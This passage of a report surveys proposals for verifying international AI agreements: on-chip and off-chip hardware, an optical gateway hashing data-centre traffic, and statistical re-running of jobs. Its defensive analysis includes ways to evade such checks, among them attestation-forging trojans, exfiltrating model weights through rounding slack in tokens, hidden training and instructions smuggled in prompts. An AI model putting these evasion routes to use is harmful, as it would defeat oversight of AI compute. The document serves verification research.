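Baker and colleagues also propose devices outside the chips, such as network taps that intercept data and meters that record power use. A verifier could add these to existing accelerators, but both sides would have to vet the taps and secure the small computing clusters that analyse the data. They judge that both the on-chip and off-chip methods could probably be circumvented until research makes substantial progress. Their personnel-based layers do not depend on chips. The logic of *p*ⁿ applies to these layers with less risk of a shared flaw, because a trojan that defeats attestation does not stop a whistleblower from coming forward.

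*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) examines countermeasures from design through manufacture and concludes that none is enough alone. It proposes combining several and applying the strictest checks to the chips whose compromise would do the most damage. Neutral authorities would carry out the verification, using methods for sharing factory data without exposing trade secrets.

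Both sides would still have to trust the approved chips and the authority that approved them. The paper is a survey and proposal, so it does not show that such an authority could work. The authority would need access to closely guarded factories and to experts in advanced chipmaking, many of whom work for companies with a stake in the result.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) proposes ensuring that tampering with chips leaves evidence, as in nuclear inspections, which is a lower standard than making tampering impossible. Ansari argues that a state could open and edit individual chips, but that doing this to thousands would be economically implausible.

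This is reasonable for attacks that require editing circuits one chip at a time. It is less convincing for stolen keys, because attacks like TEE.fail are cheap and quick to repeat. To catch such an attack, the parties would need continuous monitoring or seals that the attacker would have to break.

Ansari considers supply-chain compromise the more serious threat from states, because one backdoor can spread through a whole production run. Tamper evidence offers little protection there, since a chip that left the factory with a trojan has an intact seal. It is more useful for keeping chips unchanged after inspectors have established that they are clean. Of the 20 governance mechanisms Ansari assesses, physical inspection is ready now, while FlexHEG and attestation that can withstand attack by a state still need research.

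### Each side watches the other's devices

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) try to avoid needing a chip that both sides accept as clean, because proving a chip clean to both is so difficult. They cite the survey by Ilhan and colleagues in support of this strategy.

One design would pass all traffic between a data centre and the outside world through a gateway. A processor that the verifier trusts computes hashes of the traffic and sends only those to the verifier. Before the hashes leave the building, an optical splitter gives the prover an identical copy of the signal. The prover recomputes the hashes from its own record of the traffic and checks that the verifier's processor has sent nothing else.

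A malicious processor might still hide information in the timing or shape of the light pulses. The prover therefore adds a device that receives the hashes and sends them out again on its own schedule. The verifier doesn't trust this device, so another splitter lets the verifier's processor check that the hashes are unchanged.

The gateway must also stop the prover from smuggling data out. Network packets contain fields with arbitrary numbers that could encode hidden data, so the gateway overwrites them. The two sides jointly generate the numbers that must stay unpredictable for security. Each side picks a random number and publishes its hash, then both reveal their numbers and combine them with XOR (1011 and 0110 give 1101). The result is random if either side chose randomly, and the hashes prevent either side from changing its number after seeing the other's.

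Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* describes a common type of splitter as two strands of glass fused together, with no transistors or firmware. Both parties have to trust the splitters, but they can inspect them with a microscope. They also have to trust the building's security, because a hidden radio or an extra cable would bypass the gateway.

Each side still needs chips that it trusts. Cankaya acknowledges that securing the signal processors in optical receivers can take years even for a national security agency. The *System Overview* treats a chip as untrusted by any party that did not make it domestically. Many states have no suitable factory, so they would have to relax this rule or rely on an ally.

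The gateway exists only as a Python simulation, which handled about 39 megabits a second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have built equipment that cleans packet headers at that speed, and Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration in a few months.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a related system in which a verifier's device records commitments to encrypted traffic. The prover must then show that a permitted computation predicts randomly chosen outputs well.

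| Proposal | Who has to trust which chips | What exists | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexHEG (Petrie and Aarne) | Both sides, the guarantee processor | A prototype that measures power | States could probably defeat the enclosure |
| Network taps (Baker and colleagues) | Both sides, the taps and a small analysis cluster | A design with open research problems | Vetting these chips raises the same supply-chain problem |
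| Verifiable manufacturing (Ilhan and colleagues) | Both sides, the chips that an authority approves | A survey of methods | The authority has to be neutral, expert and welcome in factories |
| Tamper evidence (Ansari) | Both sides, the chips as delivered | Seals, cameras and inspections | It does not reveal a trojan from the factory |
| Optical gateway (Cankaya and colleagues) | Each side, only its own chips | A software simulation | Hidden work can stay inside the data centre |

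### Catching a false report by re-running jobs

Suppose a data centre completes a million jobs a day, each consisting of a prompt and an answer. The prover reports that every job used an approved model, A. In fact, 1,000 of them used a banned model, B, but a trojan in the accelerators' root of trust signed A's hash each time, so all million attestations are valid.

Meanwhile, the gateway has sent the verifier hashes of all the prompts and answers. The verifier picks 3,000 jobs at random, and the prover supplies the original data to a sealed group of computers inside its own facility. These computers check the data against the hashes, then run model A on the same prompts. If a job used model B, model A will normally give a different answer. The prover cannot substitute a new answer because it would not match the hash, and withholding the data would count as a failure.

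If a fraction *f* of the reports are false, the chance of catching at least one in *n* checks is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If *f* is 0.1%, 3,000 checks a day give the verifier a 95% chance of catching at least one false report, while re-running only 0.3% of the day's jobs. If the verifier can run only 300 checks a day, the chance is 26% each day and 95% over ten days. The total number of jobs does not appear in the formula, so a data centre ten times as large needs no more checks for the same chance of detection at the same *f*.

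The computers that repeat the jobs could also contain trojans. Cankaya proposes at least three clusters from separate supply chains, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. The clusters release a result only if they all agree. Within each cluster, a small trusted computer can send the prompt to a fast, untrusted accelerator without revealing the prover's answer, so the accelerator can't copy it.

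Hiding the answer is not enough if the second accelerator has the same trojan as the first. A trojan like the one Warnecke and colleagues built would swap in the same altered parameters on both chips, so the two answers would match and both would be wrong. At least one re-run should therefore use a different kind of processor.

Different processors may produce different results even when neither has been tampered with, because computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of operations can affect the result. In a common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, whereas doing the subtraction first gives 1. Such differences can change which word a model outputs next. Cankaya proposes that the prover record everything that affects the rounding, including the software versions, how the work was divided among chips, and how many requests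 each chip processed together. Software on another processor can then reproduce the original arithmetic exactly. Cankaya has demonstrated this on a 4-billion-parameter model, but the software is not yet optimised for speed.

Some honest jobs may still fail to match. If one in 10,000 does, a daily sample of 3,000 will contain at least one mismatch on about 26% of days, even without cheating. Over 30 days, the verifier would expect about nine mismatches without cheating and about 99 if the prover made 1,000 false reports a day, a difference that is easy to detect. If the prover ran only 50 banned jobs a day, the resulting mismatches would be much harder to distinguish from ordinary error. The parties would need to agree beforehand how to investigate a mismatch, starting by repeating the job on the other clusters.

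Zero-knowledge proofs could replace the sealed clusters, so that no verifier-controlled device would handle the prover's data. At zkLLM's speed, proving 3,000 jobs a day would keep about 28 A100s busy if each job were the size of zkLLM's test, which is a small number for a large data centre. But the proofs use whole-number arithmetic, so their results do not exactly match an accelerator's, and a leading model's jobs would take longer to prove.

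### Work that the sample does not reveal

Re-running jobs tests only the traffic that passed through the gateway. A prover could answer every customer honestly with model A and use spare capacity to train a banned model inside the data centre. The verifier would have no false answer to find until the prover tried to get the result out.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate how much could leave unnoticed. If the re-runs tolerate small rounding differences, the prover can hide about 0.1 bits in each token of an approved model's output. For 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens a second each, this gives

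200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second,

enough to export a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact re-runs would close most of this channel. Deliberate hardware "failures" could carry another 1,000 bits or so a day, at which rate the same model would take about 22 million years. But a 256-bit encryption key would need only about six hours, so a covert job with a short, valuable result could still succeed. The gateway also does not restrict what comes in, and a prover could hide instructions for banned work in ordinary-looking prompts.

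To limit hidden work, the verifier could periodically overwrite the machines' memory with random data and then ask for the contents of randomly chosen locations. A machine that had kept a secret model would lack room for all the data and would have to fetch some of it from elsewhere. The delay could expose it, because ordinary memory responds in about 100 nanoseconds, while even a very fast solid-state drive takes several microseconds. Cankaya estimates that filling the memory of a whole group of servers would take tens of minutes. Nobody appears to have shown that a device on the network can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's, so the prover might be able to store some of the data there.

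None of these methods covers a data centre that the verifier doesn't know about. In *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an online discussion of Cankaya's design, a reader objected that the parties would at least need a chip-tracking system they both trusted. Cankaya agreed that the problem was very important but considered its solutions more political than technical. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using national intelligence to look for hidden data centres, and concentrating AI computing in fewer places, which would leave inspectors fewer buildings to watch.
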